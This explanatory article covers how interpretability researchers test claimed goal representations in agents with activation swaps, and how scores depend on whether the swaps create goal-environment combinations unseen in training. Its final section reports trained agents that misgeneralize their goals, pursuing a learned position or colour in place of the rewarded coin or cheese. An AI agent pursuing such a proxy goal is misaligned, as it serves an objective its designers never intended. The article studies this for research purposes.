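# Interchange interventions on unseen combinations of goal and environment

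## What does a swap test on an agent's goal involve?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained neural network runs by examining and altering its activations (the numbers its units pass to one another). Some of them study agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment. A natural hypothesis about a capable agent is that one part of its internal state determines which outcome it pursues, another part represents its surroundings, and a further process combines the two into an action. Researchers can test this hypothesis by copying the activations thought to encode the goal from one run of the network into another, then checking whether the agent pursues the copied goal. Each test covers a finite set of runs, and the choice of runs can determine the result.

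### A maze walker and its diagram

One example is a hypothetical network trained to move through mazes, each containing one coin and one key. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and a one-word instruction, "coin" or "key", and outputs a move (up, down, left or right). After training, it nearly always reaches the named object by a short route.

Good performance leaves open how the network achieves it. One proposal is that the network contains a goal, G, whose value is "coin" or "key", and a world model, W, which represents the walls, the objects, the walker's position and what each move would do. A planner takes both and returns the action A:

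A = Planner(G, W)

The high-level model is a diagram with an arrow from the instruction to G, an arrow from the picture to W, and arrows from both G and W to A. No arrow connects G and W. Later sections use "the split" for the claim that the network holds G and W in separate internal variables that feed a planner. A network could solve the same mazes without separate variables. It might have a single code for each pairing of instruction and maze in its training data, which does not represent G and W separately, and a lookup from codes to moves. The two networks could not be distinguished by their moves on the training mazes.

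The maze walker is invented, but researchers have studied similar agents. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) located internal goal representations in a network that walks to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner of the maze. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid with walls and a goal square, and asked it for one move at a time. Some versions also had a key and a locked door.

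### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes the claim of a split precise. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism that computes its value from the values of others. The maze walker's diagram is a causal model with a handful of variables. The network is also a causal model, with a variable for every neuron and with its weights and activation functions as the mechanisms. An intervention overrides a variable's mechanism and holds the variable at a chosen value, while everything downstream runs as usual.

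Roughly, the high-level model abstracts the network when the two agree under interventions as well as in ordinary runs. Write N for the network, H for the high-level model, and τ for the translation from network states into values of the high-level variables. Let i be an intervention on the network and ω(i) its counterpart in the diagram. The condition is that, for every input x and every permitted i,

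τ( N(x; i) ) = H( τ(x); ω(i) )

For every permitted intervention i, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on the diagram. Agreement in ordinary runs is the special case in which i changes nothing, and the lookup network would pass a test of that case alone. The fewer interventions a tester permits, the easier the condition is to meet.

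### One swap, step by step

Researchers mostly use the interchange intervention, or swap, which many also call activation patching. It needs two inputs. The base is the input the network is processing when the tester intervenes, and the source is the input that supplies the new value. For example, the base could be the instruction "coin" in a maze with the coin to the left and the key to the right, and the source could be the instruction "key" in a different maze with the key straight up.

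1. Run the network on the source and record the activations at the site that supposedly holds the goal. If the hypothesis is right, the recording encodes "key".
2. Run the network on the base. When the computation reaches that site, overwrite the activations there with the recording, leave the others alone, and let the run finish.
3. Work out the diagram's prediction. Given the goal "key" and the base's maze, the planner returns "right".
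4. Compare this prediction with the network's actual move.

A move to the right counts as a success. A move to the left suggests that the site did not carry the goal, or that later layers got it from somewhere else. Up is the way to the key in the source's maze, so a move upward suggests that the recording carried information about that maze as well as the goal.

The comparison is informative only if the two runs call for different moves. If the coin and key lay in the same direction, the predicted move would be the same with or without the swap. Arghal and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of runs whose sets of optimal moves did not overlap. They also required the agent to choose an optimal move in both runs before patching, so that mistakes it would have made anyway were not counted as failed swaps.

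### Interchange intervention accuracy

One successful swap proves little, so researchers run many and report the share that succeed. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, IIA. For a set D of base and source pairs (b, s), the version for goal swaps is

IIA(D) = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b; G ← s) = Planner(goal(s), maze(b)) ]

The sum runs over all pairs in D, and N(b; G ← s) is the network's move on base b with the goal site copied from source s. The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the two moves agree and 0 otherwise.

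The score depends on D as well as on the network, the diagram and the site. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define it generally as an expected value over a probability distribution on interventions, which someone has to choose. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a Llama model does sums with cyclic concepts, even the all-or-nothing relation of causal abstraction holds only relative to a dataset of input pairs.

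A single average can hide a pattern in the failures. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, to evaluate the formula "(o1 and o2) or o3", where each o is a true-or-false comparison between input tokens. They looked for the formula's final value fairly early in the network and found a candidate site with an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o1 and o2" was false or true. Swaps succeeded at a high rate within each group and at a low rate between them. When "o1 and o2" is false, the formula reduces to o3, so a feature that tracks only o3 matches the value of the whole formula. A tester whose pairs all happened to come from that group would have reported a nearly perfect score for the same site.

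### Where in the network is the goal?

The steps above assume that the tester knows which activations to copy. The tester finds them with an alignment map, a function that matches each high-level variable to the part of the network's activations that represents it. The simplest kind maps variables to particular neurons. But a network doesn't have to devote whole neurons to single concepts, so the tester may instead need to copy the activation along a direction in activation space, which is a weighted mixture of many neurons.

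Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to check by hand. It computes "p and q" from inputs x1 and x2, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2 and h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and it answers "true" when h1 + h2 − 1.8 is above zero. It gets all four possible inputs right. Does h1 stand for p? Take as base p false and q true, which gives h1 = −0.34 and h2 = 0.94. Take as source both true, which gives h1 = 0.60. Copying h1 from source to base yields 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false". The high-level model now has p true and q true, and its answer is "true". The swap fails.

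The two hidden neurons, however, are the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, the sum comes to 1.88 − 1.8 = 0.08, so the output is "true", as predicted. The two tests use the same network, diagram and inputs, and differ only in the alignment map.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, which the same authors introduced, finds such a rotation by learning it. The tester chooses a layer with n neurons and a number k of dimensions to reserve for the goal. An orthogonal matrix R (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) turns the layer's activations h into new coordinates R·h. A swap then replaces the first k of the base's coordinates with the source's and rotates back:

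h(new) = R⁻¹ ( first k entries of R·h(s), remaining n − k entries of R·h(b) )

At the start R is arbitrary and most swaps fail. For each swap the tester computes a loss, which is small when the network gives high probability to the output that the diagram predicts. Gradient descent adjusts R to lower this loss, while the network's weights and the diagram stay fixed. On a task that asks whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation (both equal, or both unequal), DAS reached an IIA of 1.00 for a diagram with one variable per pair, compared with 0.60 for the best brute-force search over groups of neurons.

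The pairs in D can therefore be used twice in a test, once to fit the map and once to score it. Geiger and colleagues trained R on the same swaps that produced the figures just given. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) score their maps on held-out swaps. This precaution is particularly important in their case because they also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map of unlimited complexity can match any network to any algorithm.

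A perfect score also does not show what the copied directions contain. In a second DAS experiment, on the language model BERT, a set of directions achieved an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "this word entails that one". But those directions decomposed almost perfectly into separate codes for the identities of the two words. A maze walker's "goal" directions could likewise encode the word "key" together with something about the maze in which the tester recorded them.

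Sometimes swapping activations at any single site fails to change the agent's action. Arghal and colleagues moved the goal square or the agent, then copied activations from those runs at layers 7, 15 and 23 of GPT-OSS-20B separately. The agent's move never changed in 456 attempts, but it always changed when they copied all layers at once. They conclude that no single tested layer holds the information that selects the action. The success with all layers is weak evidence that this information is split across layers, since copying every layer is nearly the same as giving the agent the other input.

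### Which values may the tester insert?

A tester could intervene by writing any numbers into the goal site, without taking them from a source run. Sutter and colleagues call an intervention input-restricted when the network itself produces the inserted values on some input, possibly while under another input-restricted intervention. They say practitioners typically use this notion of intervention. Swaps are always input-restricted because their values come from a source run.

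One reason for the restriction is sheer number. Activations are continuous, and nobody can survey every setting of even a small layer. The other is that an arbitrary vector has no agreed meaning. In the recipe that Geiger and colleagues give for building an alignment, an internal value takes its label from the input that produced it: whatever the high-level variable equals on that input is what the internal value stands for. Activations recorded under the instruction "key" thus count as "key". A vector halfway between the "coin" and "key" recordings, if no input produces it, has no label, so the diagram yields no prediction with which to compare the network's move. (If two inputs produce the same activations but call for different labels, the recipe breaks down and the alignment fails.)

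The restriction weakens the claim under test. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) accordingly treats abstraction based on interchange interventions separately from constructive abstraction, which requires the diagram and network to agree for any values the tester sets.

The restriction applies to each inserted value separately and places no condition on the rest of the network's state. After a swap, the goal code comes from one run and everything else from another, and it may be that no input has ever produced the two together. The source input also need not come from training. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses "off-distribution" for interventions that go beyond what actually happens in the model on its input space. An ordinary swap is never off-distribution in that sense, but it can still create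 a combination of goal and environment that was absent from training. The following sections use "off-distribution" in this second sense.

### Three grades of test

Each run of the maze walker corresponds to a pair (g, e) of a goal g and an environment e, such as ("key", maze 4). The training support S is the set of pairs that occurred in training. A pair outside S is an unseen combination, even if its goal and its environment each appeared in other training pairs. If the mazes are randomly generated, the same maze rarely appears twice, so e has to stand for a type of maze, such as "coin in the top-right corner". The tester must then define the types before classifying any swaps.

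A swap from source (g′, e′) into base (g, e) combines the source's goal with the base's environment, giving the hybrid pair (g′, e). If the split between goal and environment is real, e′ has no influence on the agent's move. Tests fall into grades according to which of these pairs appeared in training.

- Grade 1: the base, the source and the hybrid all lie in S.
- Grade 2: the base and the source lie in S, but the hybrid does not.
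- Grade 3: the base or the source itself lies outside S, as with a new environment.

A swap of grade 2 or grade 3 is an off-distribution counterfactual.

A small example shows how the grades affect a score. Suppose training used four mazes, and the instructions appeared in them as follows.

| Goal | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 | Maze 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | in training | in training | in training | never |
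| key | never | in training | in training | in training |

S has six members, which gives 36 ways to choose a base and a source from it. In 30 of them, the hybrid is also in S. In the other six, it is ("key", maze 1) or ("coin", maze 4), and these are grade 2 swaps. A network that passes every grade 1 swap and fails every grade 2 swap would have an IIA of 83% over all 36 swaps, and a tester might attribute the shortfall to noise. Over the 14 swaps in which source and base differ in both goal and maze, its IIA would be 57%. If the tester keeps only swaps whose correct move is in the training data, the six failures are excluded and the IIA is 100%.

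Every input in this example comes from training data, but the swap is still grade 2 because it creates a new combination. In general, if the base and the source can be any members of S, the hybrids include every pairing of a goal and an environment that each occur somewhere in S. Grade 2 swaps are therefore possible whenever training left out at least one of those pairings.

A tester can also exclude unseen combinations by accident. If source and base share a maze, the hybrid (g′, e) is the same as the source, and if they share a goal, it is the same as the base. Pairs of runs that differ only in the goal are attractive because they isolate the thing under study, but when they come from S they can only produce grade 1 swaps. Arghal and colleagues patched between matched runs of this kind. Each source was the same grid as the base with one element moved, so a successful patch would have put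 the agent in a situation that the source run had already presented.

Related work shows that familiar parts can be hard to handle in new combinations. *AnyGoal* (2026) is a benchmark for world models, here meaning networks that predict what an action will do. It tests them on new combinations of states and actions whose parts stay "within the product of marginal training supports". Prediction on these combinations remained difficult across a diverse set of models. The test has the same structure as grade 2, but it pairs states with actions instead of environments with goals, and it involves no swaps.

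A further complication in Grade 3 is that the network may behave oddly on the new input before anyone intervenes. For example, when the cheese is outside the corner where it always appeared in training, the cheese-seeking network sometimes ignores it and walks to that corner anyway. A goal swap into a maze where this happens starts from a base run that has already gone wrong.

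## How can a split pass on familiar combinations and fail on a new one?

A high-level model can match a system on every run and intervention in a test but still misdescribe how the system works. Jørgensen shows this with five variables and no neural network in *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a short post about the theory behind swap tests. A high-level model of an agent with goals can be wrong in the same way, and the kind of swap that exposes the error depends on what the agent has stored.

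### Two inputs that never differ

Jørgensen's system has two inputs, X1 and X2, each equal to 0 or 1. Two intermediate variables copy them, and the output X5 copies X3:

X3 = X1, X4 = X2, X5 = X3

Changing X1 changes the output, while changing X2 changes only X4, which feeds into nothing. Now suppose the two inputs are always equal, so that only (0,0) and (1,1) occur.

In the proposed diagram, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, each variable copies the one before it. The diagram would describe the system well if Y1 stood for X1. Jørgensen deliberately chooses a wrong translation, in which Y1 stands for X2, Y2 for X3 and Y3 for X5. Setting Y2 in the diagram therefore corresponds to setting X3 in the system. The table compares the diagram with the system, leaving out interventions that set Y2 to the value it already has.

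| Input | Intervention | System (X1 to X5) | Translated state | Diagram's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | none | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1,1) | none | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (0,0) | Y2 set to 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1,1) | Y2 set to 0 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1,0) | none | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The first four rows agree, so the chain counts as a valid abstraction on the inputs that occur. Anyone relying on it would conclude that X2 controls the output, but the input (1,0) is a counterexample. Jørgensen says similar definitions have the same problem, including one in *Causal Abstraction* by Geiger and colleagues.

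The interventions do not help here because they act on X3, downstream of the point where X1 and X2 diverge. Setting X2 alone would expose the mistake, but it would also make the inputs unequal, which the restriction to equal inputs rules out.

Jørgensen argues that researchers study mechanisms partly to predict outputs on inputs they haven't tried, so it isn't enough that the chain predicts correctly when the inputs are equal. Someone who discovers that a network adds two numbers can predict its answer for any new pair, but someone who believes the chain will predict wrongly at (1,0). A commenter on the post suggested adding the condition "x1 = x2" to the diagram. Jørgensen agreed that this makes the predictions correct, but denied that it makes the chain a good explanation, even on (0,0) and (1,1). In a test of goals, such a condition at least states the limits of the claim, weakening "this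 network has a split" to "this network behaves as if it had a split on these combinations".

### Extending any model with a failing input

Another comment led to a more general construction. In Jørgensen's restatement, the inputs are the natural numbers, and a diagram H correctly abstracts a system M on inputs 1 to n. Define a new system M⁺ by

M⁺(x) = M(x) for x ≤ n, and M⁺(x) = c for x ≥ n + 1,

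where c is any output that does not translate into H's prediction for the input n + 1. The construction needs only that such an output exists. If M doubles its input and n is 100, for instance, M⁺ could double everything up to 100 and return 0 from 101 onwards. No test on the first 100 inputs can distinguish M from M⁺, and H fails on M⁺ at the very next one.

Jørgensen replied that "there is nothing surprising about this" and that researchers need assumptions to rule such systems out. The two arguments differ in where the description goes wrong. "It doubles" is a fair description of how M⁺ treats inputs up to 100, and it fails only beyond them. In the puzzle, the diagram is wrong about the mechanism all along, and the new input reveals the error. When a goal swap fails in a new maze, either situation may be the cause.

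Two diagrams can also differ only at an internal value that no natural input produces. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) includes a test case in which the correct diagram applies the threshold M ≥ 2 to an intermediate variable M and the incorrect one applies M ≥ 1. They differ only at M = 1, which never occurs on natural inputs. Swaps take their values from actual runs, so swaps between natural inputs cannot distinguish the two diagrams.

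In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues ask what follows if a network realises a causal variable only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it. They say this question matters more as search tools grow more powerful, because powerful tools can overfit.

### The puzzle in a trained network

The systems so far are contrived, but in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) produced the same situation by ordinary training. Each of their images contains three handwritten digits: a pointer, a left digit and a right digit. A digit counts as large if it is 5 or more, and small otherwise. A small pointer selects the left digit, a large pointer selects the right one, and the correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is large. The digits are coloured on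 a scale from green to red, and in the training images small digits are always near green and large ones near red.

Shape and colour therefore correspond to X1 and X2. Image-recognition networks trained on up to 60,000 of these images made no errors on held-out images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit, for example by recolouring it, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer on 26% of edits. A rule based only on colour gives answers that differ equally often, and the researchers conclude that the networks had learned the colour rule.

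More images of the same kind would not have helped. Suppose two rules both fit all the data but disagree on a fraction d of the possible edits. Any rule a learner picks must differ from at least one of them on at least d/2 of the edits, because otherwise the two rules would disagree on less than d. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove a general version of this bound, in which more data makes a difference only if it adds new combinations. Here d is 26%, so no method that learns from these images alone can guarantee an error below 13% on the edits. When one digit in ten was given a random colour, which added the missing combinations, the error fell with more training data, to 3%.

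### Three goals, three mazes and six trained pairs

An agent can have a clean internal code for its goal and still handle only the combinations of goal and maze it was trained on. Suppose the earlier maze walker is trained in three mazes, with a gem added as a third object. During training, each object is the goal in two of the mazes and never in the remaining one. The table gives the correct first move for each combination, with the untrained combinations in brackets.

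| Goal | Maze 1 | Maze 2 | Maze 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coin | (left) | down | left |
| key | up | (right) | down |
| gem | right | up | (up) |

Now consider a network with three goal units, one per object, and three maze units, one per maze. In every run, exactly one goal unit and one maze unit equal 1 and the others equal 0. Behind them sit six pair units, one for each trained combination. The unit for the key in maze 1 computes

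h(key, 1) = max(0, g(key) + e(1) − 1),

which equals 1 if both of its inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Each active pair unit adds 1 to the score of the move it learned. The move "down" also has a constant score of 0.1, and the network makes the move with the highest score.

On each of the six trained combinations, one pair unit fires and the network moves correctly. On the other three, no pair unit fires, so the constant alone determines the move and the network walks down, which is wrong every time. Training gives no reason to prefer a different network, because this one already has the lowest possible loss on the training data.

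A goal swap copies the three goal units from source to base. Suppose the base is the coin in maze 2. If the source is the gem in maze 1, the hybrid is the gem in maze 2, which occurred in training. Its pair unit fires and the network moves up, as the diagram predicts. If the source is the key in maze 1, the hybrid is the key in maze 2, which did not occur in training. No pair unit fires, and the network moves down, whereas the diagram predicts a move to the right. The network would also have moved down without the swap, so a tester could easily conclude that the copied units have nothing to do with the goal.

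There are 36 ways to choose a base and a source from the six trained combinations. For each base, two of the six sources carry the one goal that training never paired with the base's maze. The resulting 12 swaps with unseen hybrids all fail and the other 24, with seen hybrids, all pass, so the score depends on which swaps the tester includes.

| Swaps included | Passed | Total | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
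| Seen hybrids only (grade 1) | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| All pairs | 24 | 36 | 67% |
| Pairs with different goals | 12 | 24 | 50% |
| Pairs with different goals and different mazes | 6 | 18 | 33% |

The 12 swaps between runs with the same goal pass automatically because they overwrite the goal units with the values those units already have. Swaps between runs in the same maze only recreate the source run.

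The failures become easy to overlook as the number of goals and mazes grows. Suppose there are n goals and n mazes, and training leaves out a different maze for each goal. The unseen hybrids then make up 1/n of all pairs. With 20 goals and 20 mazes, this kind of network scores 95% even though it fails on every pair left out of training.

Li and colleagues propose a diagnostic that would expose this pattern. They draw a line between two inputs when swaps succeed in both directions, then look for large groups of inputs in which nearly every pair has a line. In the three-by-three example, a line joins two inputs only if they share a goal or a maze. The six inputs form a ring, and no three of them are all connected to one another. Li and colleagues first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, but this would not hide the problem here, because the network gets all six inputs right and the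 errors arise in the hybrids.

This network keeps the goal and the maze in separate units, but it has six memorised answers instead of a planner that can work out a move from any goal and any maze. Whether the six seen combinations can determine what happens in the other three depends on what we can assume about the planner.

### An agent that remembers where its moves lead

Some agents can handle pairings of goal and environment they have never practised, but fail for a different reason. For each familiar maze, an agent could keep a table of the outcomes that follow each move, and multiply it by a list of how valuable each outcome is under the current goal. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a table the successor representation.

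*Reward Bases* gives a short derivation. Let r list the immediate reward in each place, let T hold the probabilities of moving from one place to another, and let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of each place is the reward there, plus the discounted reward expected one step later, and so on:

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + … = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

The bracketed sum M contains no rewards. Each entry is the expected number of future visits to one place when starting from another, with later visits discounted. An agent that has stored M can therefore respond to a new set of rewards with a single multiplication. In the maze walker's terms, r is the goal G and M serves as the world model W.

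For example, a maze might have a fork where the left corridor ends at the coin and the right corridor ends at the key, each after two steps. With γ = 0.9, arrival after two steps counts for 0.9² = 0.81, so the stored table is as follows.

| First move | Coin | Key |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.81 | 0 |
| right | 0 | 0.81 |

The goal "coin" is the vector (1, 0), which gives "left" a value of 0.81 and "right" a value of 0. Copying in the goal "key", (0, 1), from another run reverses the two values, so the agent turns right. The copied vector can come from any maze, even if the agent has never pursued that goal at this fork. The split passes every grade 1 and grade 2 swap here.

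If the corridors are then changed so that they cross behind the fork, left leads to the key and right to the coin. The agent recognises the maze by the fork, which looks the same, so it retrieves the old table. When told to fetch the key, it turns right and reaches the coin. A swap that inserts the goal "key" has the same result. A planner that computed its route from the current walls would turn left in both cases. The stored table combines all the steps into one total, so the agent cannot correct a single step without relearning the total.

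### Changed rewards and changed routes in people

Psychologists have used this weakness to test whether people rely on stored tables of the same kind. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes the standard task, which compares how well people adapt to a change in rewards and to a change in transitions. In the original experiment, 58 people each played 20 short games. In each game, they first watched two sequences of three images, each leading to a reward. They then saw the sequences again from the middle image, usually with a change. In eight games, the two final rewards traded places. In another eight, the rewards stayed in place, but each middle image now led to the other sequence's final image. The remaining four were control games with no change. At the end of each game, participants rated which of the two opening images they preferred.

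Moving the rewards and moving the links change the value of the opening images by the same amount. Nobody saw those images during the second phase, so nobody could learn their new value by direct experience. A person who plans step by step should adjust equally to either change. A person who relies only on a stored table should adjust fully when the rewards move but not at all when the links move, because the table's entries for the opening images were learned before the links changed.

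People's behavior fell in between. Their preferences shifted more after a change in rewards than after a change in links (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But the shift after a change in links was far larger than in the control games (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), and people took longer to answer. A mixture of stored tables and step-by-step planning fitted the results better than either alone.

A second experiment used choices instead of ratings. After exclusions, 88 participants steered a figure through the rooms of a castle and decided whether to change their first move. One game added a large reward in a room that only a different second move would reach. The doors stayed the same but the best second move changed, so a table for the first room was out of date if it assumed the old second move. Fewer people changed their first move in this game than when the existing rewards traded places (p = 0.004),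 and about as many did as when the routes changed (p = 0.58). This counts against the idea that people simply learn about rewards faster than about routes, since adding a reward is also a change in rewards. Researchers still take that explanation seriously. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* ran a similar task with 130 low-risk drinkers and simulated, as one alternative, a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions.

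The castle result also matters for goal swaps. The probabilities in T depend on the agent's current behavior as well as the walls, so the table partly reflects the goals the agent had when building it. This is harmless at the fork because there are no later choices. In a maze with a second junction, multiplying a new goal by an old table can produce the wrong first move even if no wall has moved. An agent of this kind could therefore fail grade 2 swaps too.

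### Adding the environment to the table

Artificial agents that use stored tables have the same limitation in their mathematics. Successor features extend the idea from places to more general features of what happens, and Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, point out that the standard methods assume every task shares the same transition probabilities. Their alternative gives the environment a vector of its own. The value of an action becomes

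Q = pᵀ τ w,

where w describes the rewards, p describes how the environment responds to actions (the strength of the wind, say, for a drone), and τ is a learned table that the two share. When the agent applies a table learned under one set of dynamics to another, the formula is exact only for the first step. The researchers bound the resulting error with a term that shrinks to zero as the two sets of dynamics approach each other.

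Nikulski and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds, on combinations of rewards and dynamics that had not occurred in training. Its policy accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 86.7% for a standard successor-feature method. Versions of their architecture reached 86.8% when only the rewards had varied in training and 91.3% when only the dynamics had. The standard method's score suggests that outdated dynamics need not ruin performance, because in many situations the old table and the new one give the same move. For a swap test, this is a reason to choose situations in which the tables give different moves, as a random sample of changed environments may contain few of them. The study measured ordinary behaviour and did not swap any internal goals.

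### A goal stored as a place

Both the network with six memorised answers and the agent with the outdated table go wrong in ordinary runs. A tester could catch the first by giving it the instruction "coin" in maze 1 and the second by crossing the corridors, without changing any activations. An agent could also act correctly in every ordinary run and fail only when someone copies its goal.

Suppose the coin is at position 1 and the key is at position 2 in every training maze, while the walls vary. When the instruction is "coin", the network locates the coin in the picture and writes the coin's position into the goal site, and the planner finds a route to whatever position the site holds. In training, "coin" always puts "position 1" into the site and "key" always puts "position 2" there, so the tester labels "position 1" as "coin". Every swap between training mazes passes, even when their walls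 differ, because position 1 always contains a coin.

In a new maze, the two objects have traded places. With the instruction "coin", the network locates the coin at position 2 and writes "position 2" into the goal site, and the agent walks to the coin. The instruction "key" also works, so the agent passes ordinary tests in the new maze. But when the tester copies in a goal from a training maze, the agent goes to the wrong object every time.

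| Source instruction (training maze) | Base instruction (new maze) | Copied value | Diagram's prediction | Agent goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| coin | coin | position 1 | coin | key |
| coin | key | position 1 | coin | key |
| key | coin | position 2 | key | coin |
| key | key | position 2 | key | coin |

The first row is the oddest, because replacing the goal "coin" with "coin" should change nothing, yet it sends the agent to the key. Same-goal swaps were uninformative in the three-by-three example, where each goal had a single code, but here they are among the most informative. A tester who routinely drops them loses useful evidence.

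Even a test that includes the new maze reveals the problem only if it swaps between the two mazes. If source and base both come from the new maze, the copied position is correct for that maze and the swap passes. With one training maze, one new maze and two instructions, there are 16 pairs of base and source. The eight pairs within a single maze all pass and the eight across mazes all fail, so the overall IIA is 50%. The two groups of inputs in Li and colleagues' logic task showed the same pattern.

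These failures point to an error in the diagram. Its variable G represents an object and depends only on the instruction, whereas the network's variable represents a place and also depends on the picture. A corrected diagram, with an arrow from the picture to a variable called "target position", predicts the outcome of all 16 swaps. The agent does have something like an internal goal, but contrary to the original claim, it doesn't reliably carry over from one picture to another.

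How serious this failure is depends on what the tester wants to do. It doesn't matter if they only need to predict what the agent will do under normal instructions, since the agent reaches the right object every time. (An agent that had learned to head for position 1 as a proxy for the coin would fail in ordinary runs too.) But if they tried to redirect the agent by writing a recorded "coin" into its goal site, they would send it to the wrong object in the new maze.

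### Retrieval by position in language models

Language models do something comparable when they answer questions about lists. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave models sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves what. Earlier work on short lists had found that models locate the relevant pair by its position in the list and then retrieve the item stored there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proposed two further mechanisms. In the lexical mechanism, the model uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", to find its partner. In the reflexive mechanism, it uses a pointer to the answer word itself.

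The researchers built their swaps so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer. In one example, the base list reads Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea, and the question is what Tim loves. The source list reads Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers copied activations at the last word from the source into the base. If the copied activations encode "second in the list", the answer becomes jam. If they encode "Ann", it becomes ale, which is what Ann loves in the base. If they point to "pie", it becomes pie. If the copy has no effect, the answer remains tea.

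If both lists had been identical, a question about Ann would have produced "ale" under all three mechanisms, so the swap could not have distinguished them. A tester who copies goals only between mazes with the coin in the same place has the same problem.

When the list held 20 groups of three items each, position alone determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of gemma-2-2b-it's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed more. The same mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A causal model combining all three mechanisms estimated the models' next-word probabilities with 95% agreement. A follow-up, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), notes that one model may use different mechanisms on different samples. An agent's goal site might likewise hold a position in some mazes and an object in others,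 and averaging over both would give an intermediate IIA that is hard to interpret.

The models in these experiments worked with facts in a text rather than pursuing goals in an environment. The experiments still show that trained networks use positions to represent things, and that the evidence for a purely positional account looked strongest on short lists.

### Correct behaviour with the wrong internal diagram

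Khanzadeh and colleagues deliberately built networks whose behaviour fits a diagram but whose internals do not. In the ordinary version of their digit task, one internal unit represents the pointer digit, and the network uses that unit to choose between the left and right digits. In three "bypass" networks, a separate component reads the pointer directly and makes the choice. The pointer unit still takes sensible values, but changing them has no effect.

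One method tested on these networks keeps a set of candidate diagrams, intervenes where the remaining candidates' predictions differ, and stops when they all match. When it used only edits to the images, it was correct about the bypass networks' behaviour in every case. When it could also set the pointer unit, and the limit on the size of interventions was at its loosest, 97% of the runs ended with a false guarantee. All the candidates included a working pointer unit, so their predictions never differed on this point and the method did not check it. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

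## What happens when goals are swapped in trained agents?

Some trained agents learn an object's usual location instead of the object itself. Researchers first showed this by watching how agents behaved in changed environments. Another team then moved goals around inside one of the same agents.

### Agents that follow a position

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) contains the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

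One agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places. The agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. An agent that only runs right will touch some coins by accident, so the researchers worked out how often the agent would miss an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin less often, which suggests that the coin itself had some influence on its behavior. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

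A second agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. The researchers also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region around that corner. The larger the region, the better these agents found cheese in random places, but position still influenced them until the region was quite large.

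Mini and colleagues, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, later tested the agent whose region was 5 × 5 squares. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside that region and the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged. In the failures they illustrate, the agent mostly ended at or near the corner, but in some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner. Agents from the same series with a region of one square or 2 × 2 squares never went for cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares.

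Features other than position can also stand in for a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another maze agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs. In a game that rewarded only opening chests, an agent trained where keys were scarce kept collecting keys where they were plentiful, long after it had enough.

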